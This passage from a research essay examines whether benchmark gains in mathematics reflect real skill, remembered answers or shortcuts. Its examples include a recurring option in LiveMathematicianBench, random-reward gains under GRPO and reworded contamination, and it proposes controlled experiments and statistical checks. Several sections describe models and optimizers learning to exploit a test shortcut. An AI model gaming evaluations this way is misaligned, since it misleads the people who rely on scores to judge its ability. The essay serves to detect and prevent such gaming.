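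GPT-5.6-sol also gained, from 52.2% to 61.6% in the simplest harness. Jin and colleagues don't say how much of this gain came from each group of questions. A 22-point rise on the 53 questions would account for the whole gain, but real improvement on the other 71 is also possible.

It isn't certain that the rule about the recurring option caused these changes. Jin and colleagues divided the questions after seeing the results and didn't test the instructions without that rule. But the document draws attention to the option, and it's hard to think of another lesson from 35 questions that would add 60 points on exactly these items.

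The losses on the other questions are harder to explain, because those questions lack the option the rule is about, so the models couldn't have followed it. The long instructions may have distracted the models, or the models may have learned to prefer stronger statements in general. In the question about n² − 1, that preference would favour 24, which is false, over 8.

### A second set of instructions

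Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use the same benchmark in *SkillOpt* and present their results on it as a success. In their method, one model proposes small edits to a set of instructions, and the program keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation questions. GPT-5.5's test score rose from 37.6% to 66.9% after a single accepted edit, which left the instructions at 379 tokens. In a side experiment, one training question was enough to reach 59.1%.

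Yang and colleagues quote a rule from the final instructions: "prefer a justified stronger-result option over true but weaker corollaries". The rule doesn't refer to any particular question, which they take as a sign that their method finds reusable procedures instead of overfitting.

That reading is reasonable from the rule alone, since mathematicians do ask whether a true statement is the strongest one available. But the shortcut could account for the whole gain. "Stronger-result option" also describes the recurring option almost exactly, and the gain of 29.3 points is about 36 questions in a test of 124, fewer than the 53 that contain the option in Jin and colleagues' test set. Yang and colleagues don't separate the questions by whether they contain the option, so their results can't show whether the shortcut explains the gain.

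Another of their results is evidence for the shortcut. With a few hundred words of advice, Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 22.4% to 52.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6-sol's score without instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to learn that much research mathematics from so little text.

Neither the validation questions nor the separate test set guarded against this, because both came from the same benchmark. A better check for this kind of regularity is to hide the question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaces every word of the question with a mask and tests whether models still choose the right option. A model that had learned to pick the recurring option would still get all 53 of those questions right.

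### Would reinforcement learning find the same shortcut?

Both studies optimized instructions, so they don't show what happens to a model's weights. They suggest that an automatic method can find the shortcut from very few examples. Reinforcement learning would reward the same choice, but whether GRPO would find it depends on how often the model picks that option before training.

Qwen3.5-9B probably picks the option often enough for training to reinforce it. If its pass rate were 11.2% on every question with the option, 61% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. The successful rollouts choose the same sentence across questions, so their updates add up, whereas the effects of lucky guesses on ordinary questions tend to cancel.

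GRPO might not reduce accuracy on other questions the way the instruction-writing method did. That method judged its document by the total score on ten questions, so a large gain on some could hide a loss on others. GRPO updates the model on each question separately, and would penalize a preference for overstated theorems whenever it led to a wrong answer. A trained model might learn the shortcut and keep its accuracy on the other 71 questions. That would be better for users but harder to detect, because one of the two warning signs in Jin and colleagues' data would be missing.

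It would also be harder to undo, because nobody can read a model's weights and delete the suspicious rule, as anyone can with a set of instructions.

Trainers could repair the questions instead, but adding the recurring option as a wrong answer to all 71 questions that lack it would not be enough. The option would still be right in 53 of 124 cases, or 43%, so always choosing it would score more than twice as high as guessing. Trainers would also have to restore the original theorem as the right answer in about half of those 53 cases.

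### Remembered answers

LiveMathematicianBench uses theorems from new papers, which largely rules out remembered answers, but it still contained the shortcut. With older benchmarks, remembered answers are the bigger concern.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60% of each question. They checked whether the model could write the rest word for word, and whether it could answer the question without seeing the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model could do each.

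| Model and benchmark | Rest of the question reproduced | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The version of LiveMathBench in the last row (a different benchmark from LiveMathematicianBench) was released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ability can't explain the first row, because the missing 40% of a problem often contains what the question asks for. The model must have seen many of the first row's problems in training. Consistent with this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues observe that its pretraining data included a large collection of mathematics problems.

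Contamination that happened before reinforcement learning can inflate the gain from that training as well as the starting score. A model doesn't always produce an answer it has stored, and reinforcement learning can make it do so more reliably. The score then rises even though the model hasn't learned to solve the problem.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several rewards, some of which did not depend on whether the answer was correct. ("Spurious" has a broader meaning in their title than in Guo and colleagues' work.) The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on MATH500.

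| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

When the program rewarded each rollout at random, the model's score still rose almost three quarters as much as it did with correct rewards. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

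A random reward shouldn't teach anything on average, because it favours each kind of rollout as often as it penalizes it. Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to GRPO's cap on how far one batch can change a word's probability. The cap limits increases and decreases unevenly, and on balance it favours what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason by writing computer code, which it couldn't run, and its answers were more often right when they included code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. When the researchers removed the effect of the cap, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

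Wu and colleagues proposed memory as the explanation. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, so that no model could have seen them before. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards didn't, and rewards for wrong answers made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes a similar view and looks inside the models to find how RLVR activates memorized shortcuts.

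The arithmetic experiment supports the memory explanation but doesn't prove it. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and writing code-like reasoning may help less with the calculations. Both explanations could also be true, if the model recalls solutions it has seen by writing in the code-like style.

Another reply, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025), argues that several papers, including the one discussed here, tested the untrained models under unfavourable conditions and so understated what they could already do. If so, part of each gain came from learning to answer in the expected form. That would help to explain why a reward for boxing an answer raised the score by 13.8 points.

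Under any of these explanations, a 20-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 after practising with carefully written wrong options would be weak evidence that the options helped. Rewarding its answers at random would have raised the score by about as much. Comparing two sets of distractors on the same model is more informative, because memory and format should affect both runs, though not necessarily by the same amount.

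### Close copies of test questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. This misses reworded questions. The multiples question could appear in the training data as "How many whole numbers up to 1000 can be divided evenly by 6, by 15 or by both?", which shares almost no phrase with the original but has the same answer, 199.

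*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text similar in meaning to benchmark problems. It found close equivalents for 78% of the problems in a programming benchmark drawn from the Codeforces website, and exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. Training on close equivalents raised scores on the benchmark.

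It also raised scores on questions from the same benchmark that had no equivalents in the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report the same kind of gain in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. Memory of individual answers can't explain a gain on questions the model never saw in any form. The model must have learned something the questions have in common, which could be a method of solving them or a regularity like the recurring option.

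### Training for the test task

Adapting to a test's format is the most innocent of the three, and probably the most common. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied it in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by comparing more than 50 language models from before and after November 2023. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K.

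The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, old and new, on the same practice material for each benchmark, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. The developers of the newer models had apparently included more exam-like material in the original training data.

A further experiment tested the models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two formats. The newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each full answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but they did better when the same questions were presented with lettered options, as in MMLU. The newer models' advantage therefore lay in handling lettered options.

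These models are old, and developers now train nearly every model on exam-like questions. But the same effect can still occur when someone trains a model further on one kind of question. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, for instance, models tended to do best on questions with the same number of options as those they were trained on.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of format on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a short phrase from a passage. When asked which company had won a free Super Bowl advertisement, Qwen3.5-9B replied in a full sentence, and the grader marked it wrong. With an 18-word instruction to return the shortest possible phrase, it wrote only "Death Wish Coffee". The instruction raised the model's score from 10.7% to 76.9%, but the share of responses containing the right answer rose only from 96.1% to 96.6%. In a harness that asked for a short answer and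 asked again if the form was wrong, the same instruction added only 2.2 points to the score.

Format can also make a model look worse than it is. On a test that requires combining facts from several passages, GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6% when it received instructions optimized for Qwen3.5-9B. The instructions made it fill the answer field with a worksheet, but 74.1% of its responses still contained the right answer, compared with 76.8% before.

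A model that learns the format of multiple-choice mathematics may learn more than where to write its letter. It may also learn to read every option before choosing, or to expect a weaker true statement among the options. Expecting a weaker true statement helps on LiveMathematicianBench but not on an open question.

### When practice builds real skill

Practice on test-like questions can still be worthwhile, even though scores can rise for these reasons. Many students learn mathematics by working through past papers. Remembering a method from a similar problem is part of mathematical skill, and a student who can't follow the exam's instructions can't show what they know. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't treat training for the test task as cheating, and they recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

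There is also direct evidence that such training can build skill. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards made the model better at freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have remembered. The random rewards serve as a control, because any benefit from the training procedure alone should have appeared with them too.

Optimized instructions can also raise scores for legitimate reasons. Yang and colleagues wrote instructions using OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on another collection, Omni-MATH. GPT-5.4 improved from 56.6% to 60.3%, and two smaller models gained 1.8 and 1.3 points. These gains are small, but they can't come from a quirk unique to OlympiadBench. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, where a model has to follow a company's operating procedures, optimized instructions made Qwen3.5-9B check a condition before it carried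 out a payment. The instructions added 13 to 15 points in three of the four harnesses, including one that already fed errors back to the model. On SQuAD, by contrast, most of the gain disappeared once the harness handled the format.

To argue that practice built skill, a trainer needs to show a gain where none of the three explanations applies. For LiveMathematicianBench, the natural place to look is the 71 questions without the recurring option. Jin and colleagues report separate scores on these questions for two models, and both got worse, so the argument fails in this case.

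The best evidence that practising with distractors improves the skill would be a change in the mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model often answers 232 to an open-answer question like the one about multiples of 6 or 15, because it forgets to subtract the overlap. After practising on other questions whose distractors come from the same oversight, it should make this mistake less often on new open-answer questions, even when the wording and numbers are different. It should also improve more than a copy of the model that practised on the same questions with arbitrary wrong options. A general rise in the score could also come from better guessing, but a drop specifically in the errors that the distractors targeted would be hard to explain unless the skill had improved.

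## How can one test whether training built the skill?

Nobody seems to have measured whether practice with strong distractors reduces how often a model makes the errors they target on new open-answer questions in hard mathematics. The experiment is feasible because researchers have already used most of its parts for other purposes. It would be difficult to find enough questions and to rule out other explanations for a higher score.

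### The experiment

1. Choose questions with numerical answers, like the one about multiples of 6 or 15, so that each works with and without options. For every question, write down in advance which number each common error gives, such as 232 for forgetting the overlap. A program can then count these errors in open answers.
2. Split the questions by source and date. All questions from one paper or competition go on the same side, and the test questions are newer than the model's training data. A random split would put close relatives on both sides.
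3. Train four groups of copies of one model on the same questions, as in the table below.
4. Give every group the same amount of computation.
5. Train several copies per group, with different random choices each time, and test all of them before and after on the same questions.

| Group | Options for the multiples question | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strong distractors | 199, 232, 221, 166 | The right option |
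| Weak distractors | 199, 3, 40, 5000 | The right option |
| Open answers | None | The right number |
| Random rewards | 199, 232, 221, 166 | Chance |

The first two groups differ only in their wrong options, so a difference between their results is the effect of distractor strength. The third shows whether keeping the options was worthwhile. The fourth shows how much the training procedure alone raises the score, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more than 20 points on one benchmark. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes similar controls in a study of reasoning. Its training runs rewarded Qwen3 models for right answers, at random, or for the answer format alone. The training data excluded every problem that shared a sequence of words with the test sets.

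It is fairer to match the groups' computation by the total amount of text the models generate than by the number of training steps. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models write longer responses when they see options. The models usually solve the problem first, and if their result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. With equal steps, the multiple-choice groups would therefore get more computation than the open-answer group.

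The fifth step matters because the result of a single training run can be misleading. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports several runs of a method that improves prompts, tested on topics not used in training. The score on these new topics rose in every run, but the gap between it and the validation score, a common sign of overfitting, was almost five times as large in one run as in another.

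In the same study, removing the memorized answers from the best prompt and keeping only the general rules gave 57% of the improvement. A similar and easy extra control here would be to tell the untrained model to check whether any cases overlap. If that one sentence raised the score as much as training did, the model already had the skill and needed only a prompt to use it.

### Taking the options away

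The most direct test is to give the trained models new questions without answer options. A model that has only learned to compare options should do no better on these than it did before training.

Models can score much higher when they are given answer options. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH with and without options. Its multiple-choice results were a poor guide to whether it could produce the answer without options. Agreement between the two formats was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in 85% of the disagreements the multiple-choice result was too favourable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that accuracy on news questions was higher with options, by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for GPT-4o mini.

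A gap between multiple-choice and open-answer scores doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts. A model that can solve 60% of the problems and picks at random among four options on the rest will score about 70%, and it will lose those ten points without the options. The experiment should therefore compare how much each group's open-answer score changes during training.

In another version, the model sees one option at a time and must say whether it is the right answer. It gets credit only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. This detects a model that ranks 199 above 232 but would accept 232 on its own. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, the model scored about 50% this way and 52% on open answers, but it often got different questions right in the two tests, so neither test can replace the other.

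### Taking the question away

One can also hide the question and show the model only the options. In 2024, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that four open-weight models still beat random guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with twelve newer models on three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions.

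A model that scores well without seeing the question may be inferring it from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they often guessed the question and then answered it. When a model got a science question right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the question wrong. Some of the reasoning relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the messiest number. The knot question can mostly be inferred from its options, but nobody could reconstruct the multiples question from 199, 232, 221 and 166.

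Chandak and colleagues wanted to know what a model could learn from the answer options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer without seeing any questions, then tested it on options it hadn't seen.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on the options of MMLU-Pro. Testing a benchmark with an untrained model can therefore miss patterns that a model would learn through training. Language models helped write the options in both MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes the problem worse.

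The experiment needs two checks for shortcuts in the answer options. Before the main training, training a small model on the options alone shows whether the questions contain a shortcut. Afterwards, hiding the question from the four groups shows whether they learned it. Balepur and colleagues have a preliminary result from the second kind of check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was larger with the question than without it. This is mildly reassuring, but none of their three benchmarks tests hard mathematics.

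*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes an even simpler check, a program that never reads the question and picks whichever option was most often right in the training set. It would have found LiveMathematicianBench's recurring option.

### Changing the wrong options

If a model has learned to spot the style of one distractor writer, its gain should shrink when someone else writes the distractors. Researchers could train on a model's own wrong answers and test on errors collected from students, or on options that a program makes by applying rules. The test could also include errors that no training question targeted. If a model stops forgetting overlaps but still makes other mistakes, it has learned something narrower than checking its work in general.

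Balepur and colleagues give a small example of what changing the options can reveal. The question was which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

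At the other extreme, Song and Park replace all the distractors with the names of cities. They do this to find defective questions, because a model should get nearly all of these right. The same change would be useful here as a test of format. A question whose only number is 199 requires no mathematics, so if training raises the score on such questions, the model has become better at reading options or writing letters. (The test wouldn't expose a wrong answer key. A model would choose the false bound in the knot question if the alternatives were Paris and Lima.)

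*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) instead replaces the right answer with "None of the other answers", so a model can no longer succeed by recognizing a familiar answer. The paper applies this method to MMLU and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. The table shows percentage accuracy on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU, changed | Private set | Private set, changed |
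|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Most models lost more accuracy on the public questions, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues see as a sign of contamination. That interpretation is uncertain because the two sets also contain different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it avoided the phrase itself.

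This test has two weaknesses here. The new option, "none of the others", is always right, like the one in LiveMathematicianBench, so test makers should also add it to other questions as a wrong answer. In mathematics, a solver also gets credit for any wrong result that isn't listed. For example, a solver who mistakenly gets 198 will not find it among 232, 221 and 166, and will correctly choose "none of the others".

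### Changing the problem

A model that has memorized a problem's answer, such as 199, can still give it without the multiple-choice options. To detect this, one has to change the problem so that the answer changes.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) modifies 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version often has different numbers but can be solved by the original method. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different method. The students changed as few words as possible and made sure both new answers differed from the old one. A second person checked each answer.

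A simple variant of the multiples question would ask about multiples of 4 or 10, which gives 300. A harder one would ask how many numbers are divisible by exactly one of 6 and 15. The answer is then 166, which was a distractor in the original question, so a model that has merely learned to reject 166 will get it wrong.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give presentations. The chance that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and each must be sitting next to the previous presenter, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about a third of its failures it treated the problem as the original one.

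| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The lower scores in the last column, which Huang and colleagues emphasize, don't prove memorization, because those problems are also harder. The results for the simple changes are better evidence, most clearly for MetaMath-13B. After those changes, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

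*MATH-Perturb* needed a lot of expert work, but *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took its 5,062 problems from a university homework system that already gave each student different numbers to prevent copying. Each problem has three versions, and a model gets credit only if it solves all three. The best model, o1-mini, did so for 56.3% of the problems, while its average accuracy on single versions was about 68%.

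Xu and colleagues attribute such a gap to a lack of robust reasoning, but random errors can also produce one. A model that solves every problem 90% of the time, whatever numbers the problem uses, will solve all three versions only 73% of the time.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 ways of altering the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Leading models mostly handled the changes, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because this benchmark tests whether a model can read odd text, it belongs in the experiment only as a check that training hasn't made the model more fragile. Changes to the numbers or structure of a problem are more informative, and Seirênes raised a model's score on problems of that kind by about four points.

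Problems newer than the model also rule out most remembered answers, but researchers can't control their difficulty, so a score on this year's problems can't be reliably compared with a score on last year's. Testing all four groups on the same new problems avoids this.

### Which pattern means what?

The three explanations predict different combinations of results, though no single test is decisive. In the table, a gain means an improvement over the group with random rewards.

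| Test | Skill | Remembered answers | Shortcut in the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the training format | Gain | None | Gain |
| New questions without options | Gain | None | None |
| Options without the question | Little or none | Gain on training questions only | Gain |
| Training questions with another writer's distractors | Gain | Gain | None, or a loss |
| Training questions with new numbers and no options | Gain | None, or the old answer | None |
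| "None of the others", sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Gain | None on new questions | None, or a loss |
| Newer problems from a different source, without options | Gain | None | None |

Results will probably be mixed, because a model can learn both a shortcut and some mathematics in the same run. Ordinary practice could also produce every gain listed under "skill", so the gains can be attributed to strong distractors only if the group trained with them also outperforms the group trained with weak ones. If it does but only matches the open-answer group, strong distractors only avoid the harm that weak ones cause.

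### How many questions does it take?

The LiveMathematicianBench test set in *Harness-Delta Attribution* has 124 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 124) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times that of a single run, or 6.4 points. At the usual 95% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is about 12 points, or 15 or 16 questions. Better distractors gained Guo and colleagues about two points in medicine, and a test of this size would almost certainly miss a gain that small.

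Researchers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty cancels out. They can also sample several answers to each question, which reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words. With n questions and k attempts at each,

standard error of the difference = √((V + W/k) ÷ n)

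V is the variance across questions of the true difference in pass rate, and W is the noise from a single attempt by each model. For illustration, suppose W = 0.2 and the true differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives V = 0.0225.

| Comparison on 124 questions | Standard error | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 attempt | 6.4 points | 12.4 points |
| Paired, 1 attempt | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
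| Paired, 4 attempts | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Paired, 16 attempts | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |

Real data give similar figures. For a programming benchmark with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

Only more questions can reduce V. Repeated attempts can't, and they also don't account for luck in training. If copies trained the same way vary with a standard deviation of two points, comparing one copy from each group raises the last figure in the table from 3.3 to about 6.4 points. With five copies per group, it is about 3.7 points.

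Even these figures are optimistic, because the experiment will miss a true difference that only just reaches the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, it would need about 690 questions with 16 attempts each, or about 4,400 with one attempt each, before allowing for luck in training. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a well-known leaderboard fell short of the 80% standard.

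There are enough competition problems for this test, but LiveMathematicianBench's 177 questions are far too few. Counting targeted errors might require fewer questions than measuring the total score, because training should affect the number of these errors more strongly.

Altered versions of a question don't count as new questions. If 124 items were really 62 problems in two versions each, and a model always got both versions right or both wrong, the standard error would be 6.4 points, not 4.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling questions together with all their versions. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a practical guide to calculating standard errors.

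Two more precautions from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* would suit this experiment. Researchers should compare two samples from the same model, where any "effect" must be noise, and decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. Otherwise, they may find no significant difference on 124 questions and conclude that distractors don't matter, when their test could not have detected an effect. They should also name one main outcome beforehand, because seven independent tests at the 95% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

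### What can a benchmark's keeper do?

Most people who read a benchmark score can't run such an experiment. They depend on the benchmark's maintainers to keep the questions out of training data, or at least to make it possible to detect when a model has trained on them.

A benchmark's maintainers can keep its questions private. This protects against accidental contamination, but outsiders can't inspect the questions for mistakes or shortcuts. Xu and colleagues similarly complain that requiring developers to submit their answers to a central server is slow and makes errors hard to analyse. Testing a company's model can also expose the questions, because it normally means sending them to the company's computers.

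A benchmark does not need to be kept secret if it is regularly rebuilt from new problems. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) from mathematics papers posted in a single week. A language model adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs, and another check discards lemmas that still depend on the rest of the paper. The tested model then writes a proof, which a judge model accepts or rejects. The process is cheap enough to repeat every week.

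In the three batches so far, GPT-5 proved 12.3% of the lemmas from August 2025 and 29.6% of those from February 2026, and GPT-5.5 proved 40.8% of those from April. Peyronnet and colleagues present these scores as rapid progress, but the first two are from the same model, so most of the rise between them must come from something other than a better model, such as easier lemmas or the stricter filtering they introduced in February. Scores from different batches are comparable only if the benchmark's maintainers run some of the same models on both.

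The judge matters even more. The table shows the percentage of proofs in the April batch that each judge accepted.

| Proofs by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8 | 65.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3 | 51.8 | 40.9 |

Mathematicians checked 44 proofs from the first batch. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs the judges had accepted, depending on the model. They haven't yet checked the later batches.

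Peyronnet and colleagues suggest that developers can train on old batches without spoiling future ones. Training on old batches doesn't let a model memorize the answers to new ones, but if the same judge rewards the model in training and scores the next batch, the model can learn which wrong answers that judge accepts, and its score will rise even on new lemmas.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same risk in their options. He and colleagues can renew LiveMathematicianBench every month from new papers, but every batch will contain the same shortcut unless they also change how they write the options. A benchmark's maintainers can test for this by training a small model on the options from all the old batches, without the questions, and testing it on the new batch. If the model scores above chance, the new options still contain patterns from the old ones, and the maintainers should change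 the option generator before publishing.

Marker strings are an easier defence. The benchmark's maintainer puts a unique random string in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and remove whatever contains it. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the files. But the string protects only copies that include it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum or rewords it for a training set leaves out the string, and a developer who wants to train on the benchmark can delete it.

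The remaining option is for developers to disclose which benchmarks they trained on, including training sets derived from them and questions written to imitate them. For deliberate training, this is more useful than any technical defence because readers then know which scores to disregard. But it depends on developers being honest and knowing what is in their data, which they may not if they bought it or had another model generate it. A benchmark's maintainers can require disclosure for a place on the leaderboard, and can use altered versions of old questions to test any model whose score looks too good.
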